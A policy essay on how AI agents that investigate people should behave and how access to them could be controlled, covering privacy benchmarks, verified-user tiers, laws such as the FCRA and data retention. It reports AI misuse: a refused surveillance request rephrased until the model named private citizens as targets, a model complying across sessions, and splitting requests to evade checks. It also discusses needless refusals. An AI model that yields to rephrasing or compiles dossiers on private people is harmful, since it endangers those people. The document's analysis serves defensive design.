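These rates can't be carried over directly to investigations. Guo and colleagues deliberately worded the tasks to encourage leaks, and both benchmarks tested assistants that handle information they already have, while an investigator's agent looks for information about strangers. One of the wordings, a request for a self-contained briefing, led agents to include sensitive details that the recipient didn't need. That result is still relevant to investigations because a dossier is a self-contained briefing about a person.

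### From norms to behaviours

Investigators start with a purpose, because without one nobody can say which data are necessary. OpenAI's 2025 rules make this norm harder for a model to follow. If a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, the model should usually assume good intentions and help, and it must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. There is a good argument for not asking, since the question mainly stops people who are honest or careless. The model can still ask about purpose in order to help. In the Toronto example, it offers to find an official channel if the user explains why they want to contact the mayor.

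A user's stated purpose can therefore narrow a search, but it can't authorize one that the agent would otherwise refuse. If a user wants to check a builder before paying a deposit, an agent can look at company records, court judgments and reviews without looking into the builder's marriage. If the user then asks which school the builder's children attend, the agent can point out that this has nothing to do with the deposit, without needing to know whether the user lied.

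The purpose of an investigation also determines when the agent should stop. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a principle from September 2025 that an agent should act like a consultant with an agreed scope of work, covering the permitted actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. For an investigation, the scope should also name the question and the people it concerns. If the question is whether the builder has gone bankrupt, the agent should stop when an official register answers it. A request to find out "everything" about someone has no stopping point, so the agent should ask for a specific question before starting.

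An agent can get the right answer and still reveal too much, so developers would have to measure what it reveals separately from whether it is correct. In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures, 67 of which occurred on steps where the agent had successfully completed the user's task. A developer who rewards only correct answers gives the agent no reason to leave anything out. Developers could fairly easily count the searches an agent makes after it has found the answer and penalise them in training.

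Treating private people differently creates a problem, because an agent may have to look someone up to find out whether they are private. It could begin with a narrow search for public roles, such as elected office or the management of a large company, and stop if it finds none. It should treat doubtful cases as private, particularly when several people share a name, because a schoolteacher might otherwise lose protection by having the same name as a senator.

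Leaving out home addresses is easier, because an address has a recognisable form and software can check for it before the user sees the answer. The results from AgentCIScope suggest that agents already handle items with a recognisable form better than others. On average, they leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but booking details 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Card numbers look sensitive in any context, whereas the sensitivity of a hotel booking depends on who learns about it. A filter would catch a street name and number but might miss a description such as "the yellow house opposite the primary school", which is just as useful to a stalker.

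Protecting relatives is even harder to build in, because nothing in a sentence about someone's sister marks it as private. The simplest behaviour is for the agent to start no new searches on relatives and report nothing about them unless the question concerns them. The exception is necessary because a corrupt minister may register a villa in his brother's name. Even then, the agent needs to report only that the brother owns the villa.

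Some norms are mainly about accuracy, and developers know fairly well how to build these in. Lin and colleagues' system saves the pages it finds, checks claims against them before it finishes a report, and is instructed to omit claims with weak support. If two sources list different employers for someone, it compares them and may use a separate agent to settle the conflict. The researchers saw fewer contradictions as a result, though they judged this qualitatively and only on their own profiles. Checking is necessary because earlier research they cite found that the pages a model cites often don't support its statements, and some contradict them.

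Before attributing a page to someone, the same system could search more actively for a fact that would rule out the match, such as the graduation date that the Cornell accusers overlooked.

Marking confidence is also feasible. Lermen and colleagues had models rate each match on its own or in comparison with other matches, and used the ratings to decide when to abstain. An agent should also say how likely it is that none of the candidates is the right person. Evaluators would have to count abstentions, where the agent can't tell, separately from refusals, where it won't say, because only abstentions show whether it recognises weak evidence. Lermen and colleagues' results for the interviewed scientists don't make this distinction.

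A ranked list of candidates is better than a single name if a trained investigator will check all of them. But an angry user who posts a list of ten online may expose nine innocent people instead of one. When it is unclear who will read the answer, an agent should describe the evidence and give the number of people who fit it, without naming them.

Accuracy can also make harmful searches work better. Using search alone, Lermen and colleagues linked 4.4% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile at 99% precision. They linked about ten times as many when a model also reasoned about the leading candidates. Careful comparison spares some people a false accusation, but it does not protect people who want to stay anonymous from being correctly identified. Developers have a commercial reason to improve accuracy because it benefits every customer, whether a journalist or a stalker. But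 some customers will see an agent that stops early or omits an address as a worse product, so these are the behaviours that outside testers most need to check.

### One request from three people

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out where Robin lives now. Robin is a private person who left Bristol two years ago. The user might be a journalist who is about to publish an accusation and wants to give Robin a chance to respond. The user might be a survivor of Robin's violence who is afraid that Robin has moved near her. Or Robin may have left Bristol to escape the user, who claims to be a journalist or a survivor.

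The agent can't reliably tell these people apart. The stalker can copy the story of either of the others and may know Robin's birthday, old addresses and friends, so knowing such details doesn't prove that someone's story is true. A frightened survivor may give an inconsistent account and sound less credible than the person she fears.

Suppose that 1,000 people make this request with a plausible story and 20 of them are stalkers. If the agent detects three quarters of the stalkers, it still gives the other five an address. If it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest users, it turns away 98 people, some of them in danger. These figures are invented, but a detector would have to be extremely accurate before anyone should rely on it for an irreversible disclosure.

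The alternative is to give all three users the same answer, based on what the honest ones need. The journalist needs a way to reach Robin, which doesn't have to be a home address. The agent can help draft the questions and suggest sending them through a lawyer or another intermediary already in contact with Robin. It shouldn't name Robin's workplace, because a stalker could wait there as easily as at Robin's home. It can still help examine the evidence for the accusation.

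The survivor needs to know how much danger she is in and what she can do about it. The agent can explain how to contact the police or a domestic abuse service, how protective orders work where she lives, and how to check whether her own accounts reveal her address. Telling her only whether Robin lives within 20 miles would still be unsafe, because the stalker could ask the same question about one town after another and work out Robin's location.

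The stalker learns nothing about where Robin is, and the agent hasn't had to accuse anyone. This approach mostly harms the survivor. If the police ignore her, "contact the police" is a poor answer, and knowing that Robin has moved to the next street could save her life. An advocate who has met her and checked her account would be much better placed to decide. That check can't be built into a model's behaviour, but access rules might let the advocate use a less restricted agent.

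Most requests about people are easier than this one. If all three users asked whether Robin had been banned from running a company, the agent could check the public register and tell them, because the answer would do little to help a stalker.

### Small questions and the cost of refusing

A determined user can avoid asking for a dossier by splitting the job into tasks that each look harmless. Lermen and colleagues explain that the researcher who had earlier identified some of the interviewed scientists did it this way. They also cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together are enough to identify 87% of the US population. A model that evaluates each question separately might provide all three details.

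Within one conversation, an agent can keep track of what it has already revealed about a person and judge the next answer by what it would add. Staab and colleagues' defence, also called PrivacyFlow, takes a similar approach. Before the agent acts, a separate planning stage estimates what the recipient already knows and what they could infer from the new information. The agent then shares less, stops or asks the user. The defence raised the share of task sequences completed without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. Instructing the agent to protect privacy changed the pass rate for individual steps by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes lowered it.

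The planning stage would transfer well to investigations, but asking the user would not. An assistant about to share its user's medical history can sensibly ask the user whether to do so, because the user has an interest in keeping it private. In an investigation, the user is the person who wants the information, and the subject isn't there to object. The agent would have to settle doubtful cases by sharing less, or refer them to someone other than the user.

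A model also cannot connect questions that a user spreads across several accounts or different companies' products. A developer could look for patterns across its own accounts, but it would then hold a record of who had been asking about whom, which a stalker or a government would want to see.

A broad refusal tends to stop people with few technical skills, including many with good reasons for investigating, while leaving well-funded investigators and skilled stalkers largely unaffected. Lin and colleagues could build their own system when commercial assistants refused to help, but a rights group with one researcher and no programmer probably couldn't. A broad refusal would also go further than many people want, since fewer than half of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers thought assistants should usually refuse.

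The best reply is to refuse fewer things more reliably. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it adopted what it calls "safe completion", in which a model helps with the acceptable part of a request and tells the user what it leaves out. A rights group could then get help with an air base's chain of command, flight records and satellite images, and be refused only when it asked for a pilot's home address. The group might occasionally need that address, for instance to deliver a legal notice, and would have to find it without the agent.

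Tests have to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because a model that refused every question about a person would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. The contextual integrity benchmarks avoid this by making every task possible without a leak and checking whether the agent finished it. A developer could test an investigating agent in the same way, by asking about the public conduct of invented officials and planting their home addresses, illnesses and children's schools in the same search results. The agent would pass only if it answered the questions and left out the planted details.

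## Which of these norms can be enforced through access controls?

An access control is a rule that limits who may use a capability, for what purpose and how much, regardless of how the model would respond. For example, someone outside the conversation has to check the identity of the advocate who knows the survivor of Robin's violence, and approve her, before she can use a less restricted agent.

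Open-source investigators developed few access controls, because nobody needed permission to read a public web page. Governments and companies have developed them for credit files, driver records, face search and, recently, AI models that can hack. Their experience gives some idea of what would happen if AI companies controlled access to AI agents that investigate.

### Verified users

Anthropic already offers the same model under two names, with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable 5.1, which will look for software vulnerabilities but passes requests to write an attack to another model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

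OpenAI runs a similar scheme for cybersecurity. Users prove their identity, and those in the highest tiers get a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how the scheme was being expanded in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Defenders needed this access because many had met high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports.

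A verified tier would partly enforce the Berkeley Protocol's principles of competence and accountability. The provider would know who is responsible for a search and could withdraw access, much as an editor can take a reporter off a story. A vetted rights group might then get the pilot's address, which the ordinary product would withhold, when it needs to deliver a legal notice.

The record of access controls in cybersecurity is short and mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model in April, partly because one member worked for a contractor. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes only one case involving Fable or Mythos models, an attempt to copy their abilities. That is weak evidence that the tiers work, because Anthropic chose the cases for their novelty and only from those it had detected.

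Hacking also differs from investigating people in that a network's owner can authorise someone to attack it as a test, and a provider can ask to see the authorisation. The subject of an investigation usually hasn't authorised anything, so verifying a user's identity doesn't establish whether they have a good reason to ask about that person. For example, a police officer can pass every identity check and then look up his former wife.

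### Permitted purposes

Some American laws restrict access to personal information according to the reason for the request. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that compiles reports on people's credit, character or reputation may supply them only for listed purposes, such as lending, insurance and employment. Its customers must identify themselves, certify their purpose and promise not to use the report for anything else. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify a new customer's identity and stated purpose, and obtaining a report under false pretences is a crime.

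This is the Berkeley Protocol's rule about stating a purpose, but with a penalty. A model can prompt users for their purpose too, but they risk very little by lying. The Act also lets subjects see their files, find out who recently obtained them and dispute mistakes. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a screening company's report must tell the tenant which company supplied it. Most subjects of private dossiers would benefit from a similar rule.

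Two other laws cover financial and driver records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricts what banks may share about their customers, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud. Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994, five years after a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. He had hired a detective agency, which got her address from California's motor vehicle department. The Act lists the purposes for which a state may release drivers' records and lets people sue anyone who knowingly obtains their records for another purpose.

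People searching a commercial database often certify a permitted purpose by picking it from a menu. A certification can offer little protection if nobody checks it. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The Federal Trade Commission said that more than 163,000 people were affected and that it knew of at least 800 cases of identity theft. Some of the applicants had used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million and to undergo outside audits every other year for 20 years.

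Even if customers certified their purposes honestly, some of the most likely buyers could still get dossiers. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Paleka said that insurers and background-check companies would probably be keen to link anonymous accounts to real people. Insurance and employment are both permitted purposes under the 1970 Act. The Act would make these companies answer for errors, but would not necessarily stop them from searching.

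The landlord could also avoid the Act by running an AI agent himself. He doesn't supply reports to others, and the agent's developer could argue that it sells software. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring many data brokers under the Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A law for agents would need to apply the duties whenever someone uses a dossier to make a decision about another person, no matter who compiled it.

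### Licences

Most US states license private investigators. California normally requires 6,000 hours of paid investigative work, an exam and a criminal record check. Licensing enforces a minimum standard of competence, and gives investigators who could lose their licence a reason to turn down suspicious clients. Britain passed a law in 2001 that allowed for licensing, but successive governments did not bring the requirement into force, so for many years anyone there could set up as a private investigator.

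A licence doesn't ensure that an investigator asks what the client wants. A stalker's use of a detective agency prompted the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, yet the Act still lets licensed investigators obtain records for permitted purposes. It relies on them to tell honest clients from dangerous ones.

New Hampshire's supreme court took a more promising approach in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), holding that investigators who sell information owe reasonable care to the person it concerns, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks. In 1999 Liam Youens paid an online information broker, Docusearch, for Amy Boyer's social security number and place of work. A subcontractor got the workplace by telephoning Boyer under a pretext, and Youens drove there and killed her.

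This duty protects someone who never dealt with the seller and may not know about the sale. It could also apply to a company that sells agent-written dossiers, but it is less clear whether it would apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, since the customer decides what to look for. Licensing is easiest to justify for people who sell investigations. Requiring 6,000 hours of paid work from everyone who wants to check a builder would be absurd, and it would have excluded most of the people who created open-source investigation.

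### Two ways to restrict face search

PimEyes and Clearview AI both match a face against pictures from the web. PimEyes is open to the public but tells users to search only for themselves, while Clearview sells mainly to police and other government agencies. If they worked, both restrictions would help enforce the norm against naming a stranger from a photograph.

PimEyes has mostly relied on users to confirm that they are following its rule to search only for themselves, and reporters have had no difficulty searching for other people. The company has the technology to enforce the rule by comparing a live picture of the user with the face in the search, but it would lose every customer who wants to find someone else. In 2023, PimEyes started blocking searches for children's faces. This block doesn't depend on users' honesty, though software can misjudge a teenager's age.

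Clearview's restriction became firmer only after a lawsuit. In its early years, private companies and some wealthy individuals also used the service. The ACLU sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting faceprints, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to give most private businesses and individuals access to its database nationwide. This stopped a large class of uses, but the police kept their access. Limiting face search to trained professionals has not prevented wrongful arrests. The settlement also did not require Clearview to delete the billions of pictures it had gathered.

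### When looking becomes surveillance

In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires public authorities to get authorisation for covert surveillance that is part of a specific investigation and likely to reveal private information about someone. The Home Office's code of practice applies this requirement to public social media profiles. An officer who looks up a name to see whether the person has a profile probably needs no authorisation, but one who goes on to monitor the profile, or copies material from it into a record, should consider getting it.

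The code lists several other signs that a search has become surveillance, including building a picture of someone's lifestyle and combining the profile with other sources. It also includes the question of whether the search will reveal information about friends and relatives. Requiring a second person to approve such searches and record why they are necessary would enforce much of what the Berkeley Protocol recommends about proportionality and persistent monitoring.

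For AI agents, the threshold for requiring approval should depend on what the agent produces rather than the number of visits. An agent might work out someone's routine in one afternoon and never return, while an officer might need weeks of repeated viewing. A provider could let an agent check without approval whether a builder is bankrupt, but require a second person's approval before it compiles a private individual's movements, relationships or daily habits.

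Approval by a colleague can be a weak check. In 2008 Poole Borough Council authorised its own officers under the Act to follow a family for about three weeks because it suspected that they lived outside a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Since 2012 councils have needed a magistrate's approval and, in most cases, suspicion of an offence that carries at least six months in prison.

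The Act doesn't apply to a private person looking at a former partner's profile, although harassment law might. An AI company can't ask a magistrate for approval, and a user who works alone has no colleague to ask either. The simplest option may be for the provider to stop private users from crossing the threshold unless they join an organisation that has its own reviewers.

### Counting people

An agent can investigate 10,000 people for about a million dollars, so a provider can limit how many people each account investigates, which older laws rarely attempted. If the limit is 20 private people a month, investigating 10,000 would take 42 accounts about a year. If the provider verifies identities, that requires recruiting 42 people willing to register under their own names, whereas without verification it may require little more than opening 42 accounts.

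A limit of this kind enforces proportionality and restores some of the practical obscurity that slow work used to provide. It does not protect a stalker's victim, because the stalker needs to investigate only one person. A provider would also have to watch for long series of searches about the same private individual. The two patterns call for different responses. A recruiter who checks 300 applicants' qualifications looks worse than a stalker if the provider counts the people searched for, and a biographer may look worse than a stalker if it counts searches about one person.

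Detection can find misuse that a simple limit misses. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. The customer submitted about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings. The purpose became clear from the accumulated requests, since any single batch would have revealed little about it. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T, a surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it, and found no evidence that the later stages of its surveillance had reached real targets before the ban.

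Other cases went less well. One user in China, whom Anthropic linked to local policing, asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. These failures are a good reason to combine refusals with monitoring, though monitoring apparently caught some users only after they had obtained what they wanted.

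### The price of keeping logs

Counting searches, detecting patterns and auditing providers all require some record of what users asked. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. OpenAI warned in April that access to its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores nothing.

Police have used logs to catch abuse. In 2024 the police in Evansville, Indiana, audited their use of Clearview and found that an officer had made personal searches and entered real case numbers as the reason. A menu of permitted purposes would have accepted those entries, so someone had to compare the searches with the cases to find the abuse.

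But a log of investigations can be more dangerous than the investigations themselves. It might show that a reporter had looked up the same civil servant 14 times in the week before a leak, or that a rights group was interested in one colonel. A government could demand the log, or an employee could sell it. A provider that promised to delete the log might also be prevented from doing so. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

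Reviewers would also read the searches of many people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a million customers look someone up in a month and 100 of them are profiling people in bulk. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce about 1,090 alerts, about 1,000 of them for innocent users.

Anthropic's alternative is to leave the records with the customer. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began rolling out in phases in autumn 2026, prompts and answers stay in the customer's own cloud storage while automated monitoring checks them. Anthropic says the customer does any human review by default. This would suit a newspaper with sources to protect, but it would also suit a surveillance company, because the company's own staff would read the alerts.

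A provider could reduce the risk further by storing less. To enforce a limit of 20 people a month, it needs to know whether a subject is new, and it can check this by storing a scrambled code instead of the name. Anyone with the key can test names against the codes, so the subjects aren't anonymous, and the codes should expire at the end of the month. An outside auditor could then check how many accounts exceeded the limit and what the provider did about them without reading ordinary users' searches. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly calls for independent audits of hacking models and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

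### Who would fail the check?

Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, was unemployed and had no training as an investigator when he began analysing videos of weapons in Syria from his home in Leicester. He would have had few credentials to show a verification programme in 2012. Many people in the field started in much the same way. Those who most need protection may also have the least adequate identity documents. For example, an exiled journalist may have an expired passport that only the government she fled can renew.

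The cybersecurity programmes partly support this worry. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early Mythos model. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government over who would get access next. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had given the full hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group that included the US government, and had declined to name the other organisations. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* adds that Anthropic asks for a government identity document and a live selfie for some features. It can also ban accounts in unsupported locations, where some exiles' colleagues still live.

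Users can also lose access. Anthropic once had to take Mythos 5 offline, and restored access for a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. A newsroom investigating that government would be unwise to depend on such a service.

OpenAI accepts individuals as well as institutions and wants clear, objective criteria so that it doesn't decide arbitrarily who gets access. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Schneier on Security proposes funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but neither kind of funding helps someone who can't pass the identity check.

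For investigators, vouching would probably work better than documents. A press freedom organisation that knows the exiled journalist could confirm to the provider that she is a journalist without revealing her legal name, and would risk its own access if it vouched carelessly. A volunteer could start with low-risk tasks, such as locating a minaret, and earn more access through work that others had checked. Vouching favours people with connections, so some capable strangers would still be denied access. Providers can reduce this problem by requiring credentials only for searches about private individuals. An agent should be able to help anyone with research like Higgins's, which was about weapons rather than private individuals.

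### Models outside anyone's control

A provider cannot enforce any of this on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos's view that open Chinese models were not far behind Anthropic's Fable 5 in analysing security flaws. An open letter from people in the industry listed one of them, Kimi 2.7, among the models that could reproduce the ability that had caused the alarm.

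The gap matters even less for finding people, because even an agent built on GPT-4o found more than human experts did in a quick search. So profilers don't need the best model, and restricting only the newest models comes too late. A surveillance company could also build its own system, as Lin and colleagues did.

Still, a control can be useful even if a determined person can get round it. The jealous former partner probably won't rent a server, install a model and connect it to search tools, although someone may eventually package all this in an app. And while a home-built agent can run without an AI company's permission, it still has to get information from search engines, social media platforms, face-search services and data brokers, each of which can refuse its requests or charge for them.

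### When the customer is a government

Most of these controls exempt the state. Government agencies can get driver records for their official functions, and Clearview's remaining customers are mostly police and other public bodies. If an AI company checked users' credentials, an intelligence service would easily pass.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) examined what restrains intelligence agencies in Britain. It found that they appear to use AI to analyse large quantities of public and private data, for example to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. They do so almost entirely in secret, and governments exempt them from many rules that apply to others. Privacy International concludes that British agencies use AI with few safeguards, and suspects the same is true in most countries. Because of the secrecy, it pieced much of this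 together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so its account of the law is firmer than its account of the agencies' daily work.

Anthropic's own cases are more direct evidence about some other governments. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks and generate dossiers. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts shrank to one office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic could ban these users because they were ordinary customers breaking its rules, but it would have much less freedom to ban the US government.

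In 2026, the US Defense Department sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The dispute was partly about what "lawful" would allow. The law puts few limits on compiling public information, and the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling left open whether agencies may buy location data from brokers. An agency could therefore do a great deal of profiling while keeping a promise to stay within the law.

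The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued in March. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found the designation unlawful, writing that the government could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A Pentagon official later said the designation still stood (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

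The ruling helps a company that wants to refuse, but it doesn't restrict what the government may do with another company's model. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Whatever OpenAI's terms were, one supplier's refusal has limited force if the customer can sign with a rival that quickly. Anthropic's condition also concerned only Americans, so it didn't protect people in other countries.

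Some people would prefer companies to have no say in these limits, since voters didn't elect them and an army can't let a supplier choose its missions. This is a reasonable argument for putting the limits in law, where a legislature can debate them and a court can enforce them, but it does little to justify having no limits until a legislature acts. Britain's rule on social media profiles shows that a state can require its own officials to get approval to view public pages, and the same requirement could apply to an agent working for them.

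### Controls at the source

The websites and companies that hold the data can restrict every kind of agent, including those people run at home. Social media platforms can limit how many profiles a visitor opens, require a login or block programs that copy pages in bulk. The Decoder says that restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping could make deanonymisation harder, but that effective countermeasures are hard to find.

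Thousands of people may use the same AI agent, so a website that blocks the agent because one customer is copying profiles also blocks everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial solution, the Hashed User ID, which is a scrambled code that lets a site recognise one account behind a shared agent. The site could then slow down an account that has opened 4,000 profiles without knowing whose it is. This works only with agents that identify themselves, and a home-built agent can pass as an ordinary browser. A coalition wants internet-wide standards for agent identity but has not named its members.

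American law gives websites only partial support against scraping. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that copying public profiles probably doesn't break the main federal law against hacking. LinkedIn later won on its claim that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, but a site can't easily enforce a contract against a scraper it can't identify.

Platforms can also limit how many of an account's posts strangers can see. In the Reddit film experiment, at 90% precision, the matching procedure identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Hiding older posts from people who don't follow an account could therefore protect it considerably, even if newer posts stay public.

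Such limits affect honest investigators too. The researcher with the market video needed to see that the account had posted from the same town for years. Platforms also have commercial and political reasons to shut researchers out. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many journalists used to follow public posts. A platform that restricts scraping should give vetted researchers another means of access and, as with an AI company's programme, pay attention to the needs of exiles and volunteers.

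Data brokers are easier to restrict because they sell compiled information and can less easily claim to serve public debate. Under California's Delete Act, residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests and check for new ones every 45 days. The Act has large exceptions, which include much of the data covered by credit and banking laws and information from public government records. A person's address may therefore disappear from a broker's files but remain in a property register.

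New Jersey goes further for some public officials. Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses, and sue those that don't comply. The state passed it after a gunman who had compiled a file on Judge Esther Salas came to her home in 2020 and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. Data brokers have challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. It doesn't cover private citizens at similar risk, such as a nurse whose former husband is looking for her.

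Public registers can protect everyone they list while staying open to the public. British company directors used to have their home addresses on the public register. Since 2009 they have been able to give a separate address for official letters, while the registrar keeps the home address and can release it to certain public authorities and credit reference agencies. A reporter can still find out who runs a company, what other companies they run and when they were appointed.
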